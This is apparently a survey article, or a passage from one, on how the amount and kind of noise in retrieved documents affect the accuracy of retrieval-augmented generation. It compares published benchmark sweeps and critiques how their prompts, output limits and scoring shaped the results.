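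Results differ at other ratios. On RGB, the set of news questions that Chen, Lin and colleagues wrote in 2023, the average over eight models fell from 72.2% without spelling errors to 63.6% at a ratio of 0.4 and 59.4% at 0.8. (The captions attribute the ratio to illegal sentences, but the main text makes clear that the spelling errors vary.) Mistral-7B dropped from 80.3% to 61.3% at 0.8. Llama3-70B rose from 76.0% to 82.0% at 0.6 and was still at 78.0% at 0.8. It ranked seventh of the eight models without errors and first from 0.4 onwards. RGB has only 300 questions, so chance could explain why Llama3-70B trailed Mistral-7B by four points without errors, but not why it led by 17 points at 0.8.

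This paper is known for finding that some noise helps. Adding strings of random words to the gold documents raised the eight-model average on RGB by 7.5 points. Most of that gain came from Llama2-13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%, while the other seven models gained 2.4 points on average. Llama2-13B's starting score looks suspicious because it is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With spelling errors at a ratio of 0.4, the model scored only 12.3%, although it had the gold document. A score that far below guessing suggests that the model was choosing "Uncertain" or giving answers in a form the scoring did not accept. The random words may have changed the form of its output more than its reading comprehension.

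The "beneficial" label for off-topic documents doesn't hold consistently either. These documents slightly helped the two models in the table, but on RGB they lowered the average across all eight models from 72.2% to 62.3%.

### Questions whose evidence does not suffice

Both benchmarks mostly keep the evidence and add to it. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (September 2026), Chen, Hua and Xiao tested what generators do when the evidence is incomplete. They gave twelve open-weight generators 300 records with sufficient evidence and 300 without, and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The generators answered between 40.0% (Microsoft's Phi-4) and 99.3% (the tiny SmolLM2-135M) of the questions with insufficient evidence. They also refused to answer up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient evidence.

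The two error rates have to go together. SmolLM2 almost never refused wrongly, because it almost never refused. Among the better generators, the choice depends on how often evidence is missing in use. Phi-4 answered 40.0% of the insufficient records and refused 18.3% of the sufficient ones, while Qwen3-32B answered 48.7% and refused 11.7%. If a share u of users' questions arrives with insufficient evidence, the two generators make the wrong choice between answering and refusing equally often when

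0.400u + 0.183(1 − u) = 0.487u + 0.117(1 − u)

which gives u = 0.43. Qwen3-32B makes fewer such errors below that share, and Phi-4 makes fewer above it. (This counts only whether a generator answered, not whether its answers to the sufficient records were right.) The test has two conditions, sufficient and insufficient, so it does support this calculation. It does not tell a developer whether a generator becomes more or less willing to answer as the same gap sits among more and more other documents.

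Chen, Hua and Xiao tested automatic checks that judge the evidence before the generator runs. One crude check looks for the passage that shares the fewest important words with the question. On pairs built from HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, it ranked the sufficient evidence above the insufficient evidence 94.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. It worked because the distractor that replaced a needed passage usually shared fewer words with the question. The researchers then added the same five passages to both sides of each pair. One of the added passages often had the lowest overlap on both sides, so the two sides tied and the check's score fell to 54.1%. With 20 added passages, it fell to 51.0%. A tester who used only the original pairs would have recommended a check that performs close to chance on longer inputs.

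### What a single setting is good for

The obvious reason to test at one setting is that a sweep takes more computation. At the median response times that Chen, Hua and Xiao measured, all twelve generators together need about 40 minutes to answer the 600 records, so a sweep would also be practical for a test that small. NoisyBench is much larger. Most of its added texts exceed 12,000 tokens, so one pass over its 2,766 questions means processing roughly 33 million tokens of noise per model and condition, before any repeated attempts. A sweep in ten equal steps up to the full amount of noise would mean processing about five and a half times as many noise tokens.

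A tester who can run only a limited number of tests can also vary the kind of noise instead of the amount. In NoiserBench, false documents lowered scores by about 40 to 50 points more than spelling errors did. Testing only spelling errors, even at many levels, would have missed the harm from false documents. For a system nobody has tested before, it therefore makes sense to try several kinds of noise at one level each, then test the harmful ones at more levels.

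Using one agreed setting also makes results easy to compare, because current and future models can be tested on the same inputs. Testers who run sweeps tend to choose different noise levels and summary numbers, and the choice of summary can change which model ranks higher, as it did with the Qwen and Llama scores. But developers who keep optimising for the one agreed setting may not improve their models at any other.

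The best argument for testing at one setting, though, is that it can prove that a failure exists. If a vendor claims that an instruction to abstain prevents unsupported answers, twelve generators that ignored it at least 40% of the time are enough to refute the claim, whatever the results at other noise levels. Passing a test at one setting proves much less. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost two points with unrelated documents, and it would have looked robust if Lee and colleagues had stopped there.

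This assumes that the wrong answers come from the noise. They may instead come from the prompt, the limit on answer length or the scoring, in which case even a full sweep of noise levels can give misleading results.

### Random documents that seemed to help

The best-documented case is The Power of Noise. Cuconasu and colleagues gave four small generators the gold document along with up to 18 unrelated documents drawn at random from Wikipedia, and they varied where the gold document appeared in the prompt. When it came last, right before the question, Llama2-7B's accuracy changed as follows.

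| Unrelated documents | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 56.4 | 48.6 | 52.2 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 58.6 | 55.9 |

The sweep showed a loss of eight points with one unrelated document and a gain of two points with 14. A test at one fixed noise level would have shown at most one of these results. Results also depended on the model and the position of the gold document. MPT-7B's score rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four unrelated documents, Falcon-7B's fell from 43.3% to 37.0% with eight, and Llama2's fell to 31.1% with four when the gold document came first.

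The much-quoted gain of "up to 35%" comes from a different experiment, in which the prompt was not guaranteed to include the gold document. Llama2 answered 18.7% of the questions correctly when given four documents from a real retriever. With 15 random documents added before those four, it answered 25.3% correctly, a relative gain of about 35% but an absolute gain of only 6.6 percentage points. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped, which suggested that the content of the added text hardly mattered.

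Cuconasu and colleagues offered a tentative explanation. Earlier research had linked degenerate output in transformers to attention that is highly concentrated on a few input tokens. Random documents tripled the entropy of the attention scores, meaning that attention was less concentrated. The researchers said this did not settle the question.

They had varied the number, kind and position of documents, as well as the retriever and the model, but kept other settings fixed. Every prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens and allowed the model to reply "NO-RES" instead of answering. The software cut off every output after 15 tokens, and all models ran in compressed 4-bit form.

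### The same sweep with another prompt

Two years later, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *The Powerless Noise* and got nearly the same results. Llama2's score rose from 56.5% to 58.7% with 14 random documents. In the experiment with four retrieved documents, it rose from 18.7% to 26.1%, a slightly larger gain than in the original.

They then kept the prompt and the 15-token limit but switched to newer models of similar size, with the gold document last. Fourteen random documents now lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for Mistral-7B, 2.6 for Falcon3-7B and 7.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama3-8B's accuracy instead rose from 14.6% with the gold document alone to 67.9% with 14 random documents added, but this large apparent benefit does not seem to be real.

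Random documents helped Llama3 by making it less likely to continue the prompt as if it were a form to fill in. With the gold document alone, 73.6% of the model's responses contained placeholder text, a row of underscores followed by a fragment of the instruction such as "extract max 5 tokens". Of these responses, 98.5% counted as wrong, so they account for about 72 of the 85 points that Llama3 lost on clean input.

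The prompt was part of the problem because the original study gave it to the models as raw text. Chat models learn from conversations with special markers around each turn, and the standard practice is to put prompts in the same format, called the chat template. Mazuryk and colleagues first added the template, then raised the output limit to 100 tokens, and finally removed the five-token rule and the NO-RES option from the instruction. Accuracy is in per cent.

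| Configuration | Llama2, gold only | Llama2, 14 random added | Change | Llama3, gold only | Llama3, 14 random added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and limit | 60.9 | 61.0 | +0.1 | 14.6 | 67.9 | +53.3 |
| Chat template added | 9.1 | 22.9 | +13.8 | 67.5 | 35.2 | −32.4 |
| 100-token limit as well | 54.7 | 68.9 | +14.3 | 77.7 | 80.8 | +3.0 |
| Revised instruction as well | 81.3 | 78.9 | −2.4 | 87.0 | 85.1 | −2.0 |

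With the template alone, Llama3's gain of 53 points became a loss of 32. The cause this time was the output limit. Chat models often introduce their answers, and a typical response began "The answer can be found in Document", gave the document's number and title, and ran out of tokens before reaching the answer. The limit cut short 46.0% of Llama3's wrong answers with the gold document alone and 73.6% with 14 random documents. Multiplied by the error rates, these shares come to 15% and 48% of all answers. This increase of 33 points accounts for the entire loss, while the rate of all other errors stayed at about 17%. The noise apparently made Llama3 wordier but no worse at finding the answer.

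The higher limit removed most of this problem but left another. With the gold document alone, 51.7% of Llama2's wrong answers contained "NO-RES", but some of these were not really refusals. When asked who the Yellow Rose of Texas was named after, the generator wrote "Emily Morgan" and then "NO-RES". The gold document gives Emily Morgan as another name for Emily D. West, but the answer counted as wrong because it did not contain the exact words "Emily D. West".

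With the revised instruction, all five models scored between 81% and 87% when given the gold document alone, and adding 14 random documents lowered each score by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Luo and colleagues also found a small effect when they gave gpt-5-mini unrelated documents. For the five models, most of the original benefit came from random documents making up for an artificially low baseline.

However, the revised instruction removes the option to refuse, which a product needs when its retriever finds no evidence. Mazuryk and colleagues also tried a softer instruction that allowed the generator to respond that it was unsure. Scores with the gold document alone were three to eleven points lower, and the effect of noise again differed between models. With 14 random documents, Qwen2.5 gained 2.2 points and Llama2 lost 5.0.

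### How far the replication reaches

Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from the prompt, the output limit and the scoring, not from the noise itself. Their evidence is convincing for gold documents combined with random ones, but weaker in a few other cases.

The replication used only the original settings for the experiment with retrieved documents. The 35% figure comes from that experiment, so the paper doesn't show whether it would hold with a better prompt. It probably would not, given the results elsewhere, but the 18.7% baseline is also low because the retriever often failed to find documents containing the answer, and a longer output limit can't fix that.

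The replication's tests with new models and prompts also used only 0, 10, 12 and 14 random documents. The original curve for Llama2 dipped with one to four random documents, so these tests would have missed any similar dip under the revised instruction. The replication varied the configuration more than the original study did, but it tested fewer noise levels.

The role of compression is unclear too. The paper reports that the effect persists at full precision, and for MPT it does. But in the appendix, full-precision Llama2 scores 60.9% with the gold document alone, 41.0% with four random documents, and 53.6% with 14. The main results list the same model at 61.0% with 14, and the paper does not explain the seven-point gap between the two runs.

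### A curve for one configuration

The Power of Noise tested eleven document counts, three positions and four models, far more than most tests of RAG, but it used a single prompt and output limit. The robustness curve R(x) in the weighted sum also depends on the rest of the set-up, so it can be written R(x, c), where c stands for everything other than x. The sum estimates reliability only if c matches the system in use. For example, a company whose assistant writes full paragraphs learns little from a curve measured with a 15-token limit, however many noise levels the curve covers.

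Testing every noise level with every prompt would take many runs, but most of the problems in this case were visible at the two ends of the sweep. Running four configurations with zero and 14 random documents takes eight runs per model, fewer than the eleven document counts in the original sweep. For Llama3, those eight runs show the effect of noise changing sign three times. Reading a sample of the wrong answers from each end would have revealed the placeholders and the cut-off sentences. When a model scores 14.6% with the answer in its prompt, the tester has reason to check its outputs before adding any noise.

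## Experiments that vary the amount of noise

Testing only the two ends of a sweep can expose a faulty prompt, but it doesn't show where accuracy starts to fall. Chen and colleagues were early to test the levels in between. Their benchmark, RGB, has 300 basic questions in English and 300 in Chinese, and they tested six language models from 2022 and 2023 on them at five noise ratios. Average English accuracy was 91.1% without noise, 82.2% at 60% noise, and 67.1% at 80%. Accuracy fell most steeply between 60% and 80% noise in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and language. Over that step, the number of documents containing the answer goes from two to one. The sweep stopped at 80%, so it did not test what happens when no document contains the answer.

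### A decline that keeps steepening

Zhang and colleagues tested noise ratios up to 100%. Their benchmark, Magic Mushroom, contains 7,468 single-hop questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and 3,925 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA. The published scores come from a public test set of 1,584 single-hop and 841 multi-hop questions. Each question has its own stock of ten gold documents, ten false ones, and seven each of distractors, low-quality passages and unrelated passages. For each noise ratio, the software draws ten documents at random from this stock. Ten of the 31 noise documents in the stock are false, so false documents make up about a third of the noise in a typical prompt.

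The main test covered ten generators, ranging in size from Llama-3.2 1B to DeepSeek-R1. With plain RAG, their average correctness on single-hop questions fell as follows.

| Noise ratio | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten generators | 79.1 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 72.9 | 62.6 | 45.7 | 17.3 |
| Points lost per gold document replaced since the previous level | – | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 8.5 | 28.4 |

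Zhang and colleagues describe a critical threshold at 50% noise, followed by an "avalanche-style collapse". Replacing the first five of the ten gold documents lowers the score by only about six points in total. The decline speeds up at 50% noise and again after 70%, and nearly half of the total loss comes from replacing the last gold document. The 50% threshold reasonably marks where the damage becomes noticeable, but most of the damage occurs at higher noise levels.

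The average hides some large changes in rank. Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the second-smallest model in the test, has the best plain RAG score on clean input, with 88.0 against 85.2 for DeepSeek-R1, which is hundreds of times larger. At 90% noise, the smaller model scores 30.9 and ranks eighth of ten, while DeepSeek-R1 scores 57.9. Qwen-2.5 1.5B leads on clean input because it almost never refuses to answer (0.6% of clean questions, against 7.8% for DeepSeek-R1). If refusals are left out, DeepSeek-R1 is ahead on clean input too, by 92.4 to 88.5. Someone who chose between the two from the clean scores alone would pick the much cheaper Qwen-2.5 1.5B, which performs poorly under heavy noise.

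### Where retrieval stops helping

Zhang and colleagues report how six generators score on single-hop questions without retrieval, which gives a baseline for judging whether RAG helps. Llama-3.1 8B scores 36.8 without documents, 44.9 with one gold document among nine noise documents, and 18.0 with ten noise documents. All six generators score 3.5 to 17.7 points above their baseline when the gold document is included and 4.8 to 27.0 points below it with only noise documents. The smallest gains, 3.5 and 4.0 points, come from two Llama-based 70B models that answer more than half of the questions correctly without documents. The 3.5-point gain is no larger than the sampling error.

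For these questions, then, retrieval pays off on average even when nine documents in ten are bad, provided that the tenth is good.

The hallucination, confusion and rectification rates show what changes along the way. They add up: the score with documents equals the no-retrieval score, plus the wrong answers that documents put right, minus the right answers that documents spoil or turn into refusals. For Llama-3.1 8B, this gives

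- clean input: 36.8 + 49.9 − 2.4 − 0.2 = 84.1
- 90% noise: 36.8 + 21.4 − 12.8 − 0.4 = 45.0
- 100% noise: 36.8 + 5.5 − 23.4 − 0.8 = 18.1

(The last two differ from the measured scores by 0.1 because of rounding.) Between clean input and 90% noise, the gain from corrected answers shrinks by 28.5 points, while the loss from spoiled answers grows by 10.4 points. Most of the decline over that range therefore comes from the documents correcting fewer answers. They spoil more answers than they correct only when no gold documents remain.

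The pattern is different for multi-hop questions, where all five generators with published scores did better with ten noise documents than with no documents. Llama-3.1 8B scored 51.2 with the noise and 25.1 without it, partly because it refused less often, 11.5% of the time instead of 51.7%. But Llama-3.1 70B gained 18.2 points while its refusals fell by only 9.3, so fewer refusals can't explain all of the improvement. The way Zhang and colleagues made the noise probably contributed too. They made the false multi-hop documents by changing some key words in gold sentences, and a changed sentence can still contain a name or a link that the question needs. In the example from their instructions to GPT-4, a radio station that plays "a mix of Hindi and Regional music" becomes one that plays only Hindi music, which is still partly right. If many documents retain evidence like this, the 100% noise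 level in the multi-hop test still contains some evidence, and the test cannot be used to find the point where retrieval stops helping.

### Methods that trade places

Magic Mushroom also compares plain RAG with four methods meant to limit the damage from noise. ChainofNote has the generator write notes on the documents before it answers. CRAG checks the documents first and tries to repair or replace poor ones. DRAGIN uses the generator's confidence during generation to decide whether to retrieve. SKR asks the generator beforehand whether it needs outside information, and skips the documents if the answer is no. These are the single-hop scores with Llama-3.1 8B, which gets 36.8 without retrieval.

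| Method | 0% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 84.1 | 76.8 | 73.9 | 59.9 | 44.9 | 18.0 |
| ChainofNote | 87.1 | 80.2 | 74.9 | 63.7 | 45.2 | 14.5 |
| CRAG | 70.9 | 68.2 | 65.4 | 55.4 | 37.3 | 21.7 |
| DRAGIN | 57.0 | 54.6 | 53.1 | 49.3 | 41.4 | 30.9 |
| SKR | 41.5 | 40.3 | 39.1 | 38.0 | 38.4 | 36.7 |

SKR is last on clean input and first at full noise. It loses less than five points over the whole range because it hardly uses its documents, not because it is robust to noise. The no-retrieval score is 36.8. If SKR used the documents for one question in ten and answered the rest from memory, it would score 0.1 × 84.1 + 0.9 × 36.8 = 41.5 on clean input and 0.1 × 18.0 + 0.9 × 36.8 = 34.9 at full noise. The one-in-ten share was chosen to match the clean score, but the prediction for full noise is also within two points of the measured 36.7.

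How much this crossing matters depends on how often the retriever fails completely. If every question gets either ten gold documents or none, plain RAG stays ahead of SKR until about 70% of questions get none, and few people would deploy a retriever that fails that often. (The same calculation for Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama-3.1 70B gave a break-even point of 14%, which a real system could easily reach.) With DeepSeek-R1 as the generator, SKR overtakes plain RAG at about 37%, because a model that can answer more questions without documents loses less by skipping them.

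ChainofNote's performance curve is more worrying. On single-hop questions, it does slightly better than plain RAG until no gold documents remain. On multi-hop questions with the same generator, the two methods switch rank twice as noise increases.

| Noise ratio | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 84.1 | 83.1 | 81.3 | 78.3 | 68.7 | 51.2 |
| ChainofNote | 85.5 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 72.8 | 64.5 | 59.7 |

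ChainofNote leads by 5.4 points at 40% noise, trails by 5.5 at 60%, and leads by 8.5 at 100%. All three gaps exceed the margin of error, which is under five points with 841 questions. Someone who tested only clean input and 100% noise would see ChainofNote ahead both times and miss the range where it does worse. The drop also occurs with other generators. Between 40% and 60% noise, the four larger generators in the multi-hop test lose 8 to 14 points with ChainofNote and at most 3 with plain RAG. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop.

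Even the best document length depends on the noise level. Shorter documents gave better answers when noise was low, and longer ones did when it was high. The extra text may have helped the generator identify which documents were reliable.

### The same ratio with different contents

The noise ratio is the share of bad documents, regardless of how bad each one is. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the sweep with one kind of noise at a time, using Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B. False documents did the most damage and unrelated ones the least. Without false documents, the sharp decline began at about 90% noise instead of 50%.

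The paper overstates one result. It cites SKR scores of 40.56 with Llama and 23.02 with Qwen as evidence that false documents do serious damage even at a 10% ratio. But SKR scored only 41.5 and 25.5 on clean input, so its scores fell by about 1 point with Llama and 2.5 points with Qwen.

The late decline without false documents suggests a reason for the bend in the mixed-noise curve. At 50% noise, a prompt holds five gold documents and an average of 1.6 false ones. At 70% it holds 3 and 2.3, and at 90% it holds 1 and 2.9, so the false documents outnumber the gold ones above a noise ratio of about 76%. If a generator tends to follow whatever most of its documents agree on, its score should fall quickly around that ratio. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both curves.

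Zhang and colleagues also built four fixed mixes to imitate settings such as a poorly moderated forum or a health search full of misinformation. The table shows how many documents out of ten were of each kind in each mix, along with the scores with Llama-3.1 8B.

| Scenario | Gold | False | Distractors | Low quality | Unrelated | Plain RAG | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 46.8 | CRAG, 54.8 |
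| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 75.2 | ChainofNote, 75.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 69.9 | ChainofNote, 74.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 47.5 | DRAGIN, 48.0 |

Scenarios 1 and 2 both have 70% noise, but plain RAG scores 28 points higher in scenario 2. It also scores 23 points higher in scenario 3 than in scenario 1, even though scenario 3 has more noise. In the main sweep, prompts at 70% noise had an average of 2.3 false documents, and the score was 59.9, between the scores for scenarios 1 and 2. Each point on the main curve therefore averages over very different prompts, and a company whose retriever returns few false documents should expect a better curve than the published one. The number of false documents doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because plain RAG does about equally well in scenarios 1 and 4, even though scenario 4 has more false documents and less gold.

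The best choice of method is just as sensitive to the scenario. ChainofNote is best in scenario 3 but scores 35.9 in scenario 4, nearly 12 points below plain RAG.

### A gradual decline, and a model that explains it

Some sweeps show no collapse. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) tested FLAN-T5-base, a small Google model from 2022, on 500 questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A retriever fetched two or five chunks per question from about 21,000 paragraphs, and each chunk then had a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being replaced with a random one. The table shows averages over four configurations. The hit rate is the share of questions for which at least one chunk came from the right paragraph, and F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

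| Replacement probability | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.561 |
| F1 | 0.548 | 0.485 | 0.442 |
| F1 divided by hit rate | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Muthyam calls this decline gradual rather than abrupt. Magic Mushroom found a steep decline, but only beyond 50% noise, where Muthyam took no measurements. Between 10% and 30% noise, where the two studies overlap, Muthyam's decline was much steeper. Muthyam's system lost 19% of its F1, while Magic Mushroom's ten generators lost about 2% of their average score.

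A simple model accounts for much of the difference. It comes from none of these papers and leaves out a lot. Suppose that the retrieved set contains m gold documents and that each is replaced, independently of the others, with probability p. All of them disappear with probability p^m, so at least one survives with probability

1 − p^m

| Gold documents (m) | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 50% | p = 70% | p = 90% |
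|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 99% | 91% | 75% | 51% | 19% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 83% | 41% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 65% |

As noise increases, the chance that the evidence remains falls linearly when there is a single gold document, while with many copies it barely changes at first and then drops steeply.

Most SQuAD questions have one source paragraph, so m should be close to 1 in Muthyam's test. The model then predicts that the hit rate at 30% noise is 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 times the hit rate at 10%. The measured ratio is 0.561/0.711 = 0.79. For one configuration, with five chunks of up to 140 tokens, Muthyam also measured a hit rate of 0.850 without noise. The model predicts that this falls to 0.680 at 20% noise, and the measured rate was 0.706. With 500 questions, a gap of that size could be due to chance alone. Some paragraphs were also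 long enough to fill two chunks, and either one counts as a hit.

The model does not cover the last row of Muthyam's results, where F1 stays at about 0.77 times the hit rate throughout. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from missing evidence, and the random chunks did little further harm. Random documents also did little harm in the replication of *The Power of Noise* once Mazuryk and colleagues had fixed the prompt.

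However, Muthyam's F1 scores call for some caution. The study gives no clean average for the same four configurations, and F1 at 10% noise is higher than the average clean F1 at any number of chunks. Input length may have affected the scores, because the prompt put the question after the documents and the software cut off inputs at 512 tokens, so a long input could have lost part of its question. On clean input, the configuration with five 120-token chunks had the answer in its prompt most often (81.8% of the time), but its F1 was only 0.242. Average F1 also fell from 0.540 with three chunks to 0.426 with five. Muthyam attributes this to too much context, possibly including truncation. If truncation is the main cause, the low scores reflect a fault in the set-up, like the 15-token output limit in The Power of Noise.

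Magic Mushroom's single-hop test removes a fixed number of copies of the fact rather than a random number, so at least one of the ten remains at every noise level below 100%. If one copy were always enough, the curve would be flat up to 90% and then drop. The measured curve starts nearly flat and drops most at the end, and redundancy explains both. Redundancy doesn't explain the 27 points lost between 50% and 90%, when the fact is still in the prompt. Competition from false documents more likely explains that loss.

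When a question needs several facts, their survival probabilities multiply. With two facts, each in one document, both survive with probability (1 − p)², which is 81% at p = 10% and 49% at p = 30%. The point where a robustness curve bends therefore depends partly on how many copies of the evidence the testers supplied.

### The same questions with a different curve

Caldas and de Souza (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also ran thirteen models on RGB's 300 English questions at the same five noise ratios. Four of the models are extractive, meaning they can only copy a span of text from the documents, and the other nine write their own answers. The researchers limited every model to 1,500 tokens of context because some could not take more. They repeated each test five times with different draws of documents.

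The average accuracy of the thirteen models fell almost linearly, by 7.6, 6.3, 6.3 and 7.6 points over the four increases in noise. For the six models that Chen and colleagues tested in English, the drops were 2.6, 1.4, 4.8 and 15.1 points. Even closely related models differed between the studies. ChatGPT fell from 96.3% to 76.0% in the original study, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the same family, fell from 88.4% to 45.6% in the new one. The studies used different prompts, scoring rules, context limits and model versions, and their results don't isolate the effect of any one of these.

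The individual curves in the new study are still comparable with each other.

| Model | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.8 | 94.3 | 90.6 | 85.5 | 81.5 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.3 | 93.5 | 89.6 | 85.3 | 80.4 | 14.9 |
| Nous Hermes 2 7B | 95.8 | 85.8 | 80.3 | 77.2 | 74.2 | 21.6 |
| GPT4All 13B | 86.5 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 63.3 | 57.8 | 28.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 91.6 | 78.1 | 72.7 | 70.0 | 60.2 | 31.4 |
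| Llama 3 8B | 93.3 | 88.6 | 81.6 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88.4 | 76.4 | 66.6 | 57.3 | 45.6 | 42.8 |

Nous Hermes 2 and Llama 3 8B score within three points of each other up to 40% noise, a difference smaller than the sampling error for 300 questions. Nous Hermes 2 leads by 8.3 points at 60% noise and by 13.7 at 80%. A buyer who tested both only at 20% would have called them equal. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores slightly above GPT4All at the lowest noise level and 12 points below it at the highest.

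Caldas and de Souza measure robustness by subtracting accuracy at 80% noise from accuracy on clean input. By that measure, GPT4All is more robust than Phi-3 Mini, although Phi-3 Mini is more accurate at all five levels tested. GPT4All loses less mainly because it is less accurate on clean input to begin with. The measure also uses only two of the five levels, so it shouldn't be used to rank the models.

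### Sweeps that only add documents

Papers that introduce a new RAG method often include a short experiment that varies the amount of noise, to show that the method is robust. Three recent papers add unrelated material to a real retriever's results, and all three report small losses in performance.

In *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues trained a small model, EviOmni, to reason about the retrieved passages and then extract the useful parts. They added zero, two, four, six or eight irrelevant passages to five retrieved ones, so that added noise made up as much as 62% of the input. EviOmni did better with eight irrelevant passages added than FILCO, an older filtering method, did with none.

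In *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, Dong, Lin and Ding (2026) describe a system that labels each document as supportive, contextual or irrelevant, keeps the labels in a running record, and searches again if something is missing. They added random documents to the top five until the random ones made up about 30%, 50% or 70% of the set, which took about twelve extra documents at the 70% level. They report that F1 fell only marginally.

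*RouteDRAG* trains a system to decide when a question about a long document needs several rounds of searching. Its highest noise setting adds half as many irrelevant items as the retriever returned. At that setting, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 73.9% on DocBench and from 53.8% to 52.3% on MMLongBench-Doc, a harder benchmark. Adding unrelated pages to the documents themselves lowered accuracy to 74.5% and 51.3%, respectively. On MMLongBench-Doc, noise in the retrieved results hurt a rival system, TAP-RAG, more than RouteDRAG, whose lead grew from 8.8 to 13.5 points. On DocBench, the lead stayed at about six points.

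Losses should be small when no evidence is removed, which in the redundancy model means that p is zero throughout. The added documents are also the mildest kind. Unrelated text did the least damage in Magic Mushroom, and a system that labels documents one by one should reject it most easily. At "70% noise", Dong and colleagues add a dozen irrelevant documents to five retrieved ones, whereas Magic Mushroom replaces seven of ten gold documents, two or three of them with false ones. A reader who put the two results on one graph would conclude that the newer method had nearly solved the problem, even though its test was much easier.

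These sweeps do support the narrower claims that a method can ignore irrelevant padding and that one method ignores it better than another. That is useful to an engineer who wants to raise k, but it gives little indication of how the methods would perform with a weaker retriever.

### Which generations of models the sweeps cover

| Study | Newest generator tested | Noise range | What happens to the evidence |
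|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen-7B-Chat (2023) | 0–80% | one useful document left in five |
| Muthyam | FLAN-T5-base (2022) | 10–30% | each chunk has up to a 30% chance of replacement |
| Caldas and de Souza | GPT-4o (2024) | 0–80% | a fifth of the documents still useful |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B (2024) | 0–62% added | all kept |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 0–100% | none left at the top level |
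| Dong and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini (2025) | about 30–70% added | all kept |
| RouteDRAG | Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 0–33% added | all kept |

None of these sweeps includes a model released in 2026. Luo and colleagues tested gpt-5-mini, from 2025, at only three noise levels, with zero, two and four distractors. *RAGStress* (2026) tests a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, but it always retrieves five chunks and varies how they are corrupted rather than how many are bad.

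Better generators lose less accuracy to noise when some of the evidence remains. On the same inputs, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 43 points by 80% noise and GPT-4o lost 14. Performance at the end of the curve, where no gold document remains, has improved much less. The strongest combination in Magic Mushroom at 90% noise, DeepSeek-R1 with ChainofNote, scored 72.4 with one gold document left and 27.5 with none. A better generator can find one good document among nine bad ones, but without any good document it has to rely on what it learned in training or refuse to answer. These older results suggest that newer models are likely to have flatter curves with a sharper drop at the end, so a test at a moderate noise level would reveal even less about that drop than it does now.

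## Experiments that vary the kind and severity of noise

In Magic Mushroom, two mixes with 70% noise led to scores 28 points apart, so the noise ratio alone does not measure how harmful the noise is. Several studies have graded noise by severity, and they give little reason to think that severity or any other scale can rank every kind of noise so that every system's accuracy falls steadily along it. If such a scale existed, a single sweep along it would be enough.

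### Twelve corruptions of the same document

*RAGStress*, published in October 2026, comes closest to fully testing the idea. Yang, Ma and Du of Amazon turned 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects into short reference articles, each of which names the correct option. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, then wrote twelve corrupted versions of each article, one for each combination of four types of corruption and three levels of severity (subtle, moderate and obvious).

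| Type | What Haiku changed | How "obvious" differs from "subtle" |
|---|---|---|
| Factual corruption | Replaced the correct option with a wrong one | The wrong option is less plausible |
| Contradiction | Kept the correct answer but added a claim that another option is correct | The added claim is bolder |
| Numeric typo | Changed a number in the correct answer but kept its letter | The error is larger |
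| Relevance poisoning | Kept the correct answer but added two or three off-topic sentences | The sentences are further from the subject |

Severity means something different in each row. A more severe factual corruption is less believable, while a more severe contradiction is more forceful.

Five models each answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions: without retrieval, with clean documents, with each of the twelve corruptions separately, and with all versions of the documents mixed together. The retriever always returned five chunks, and a filter determined which versions it could find. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three severities where they apply.

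| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean documents | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
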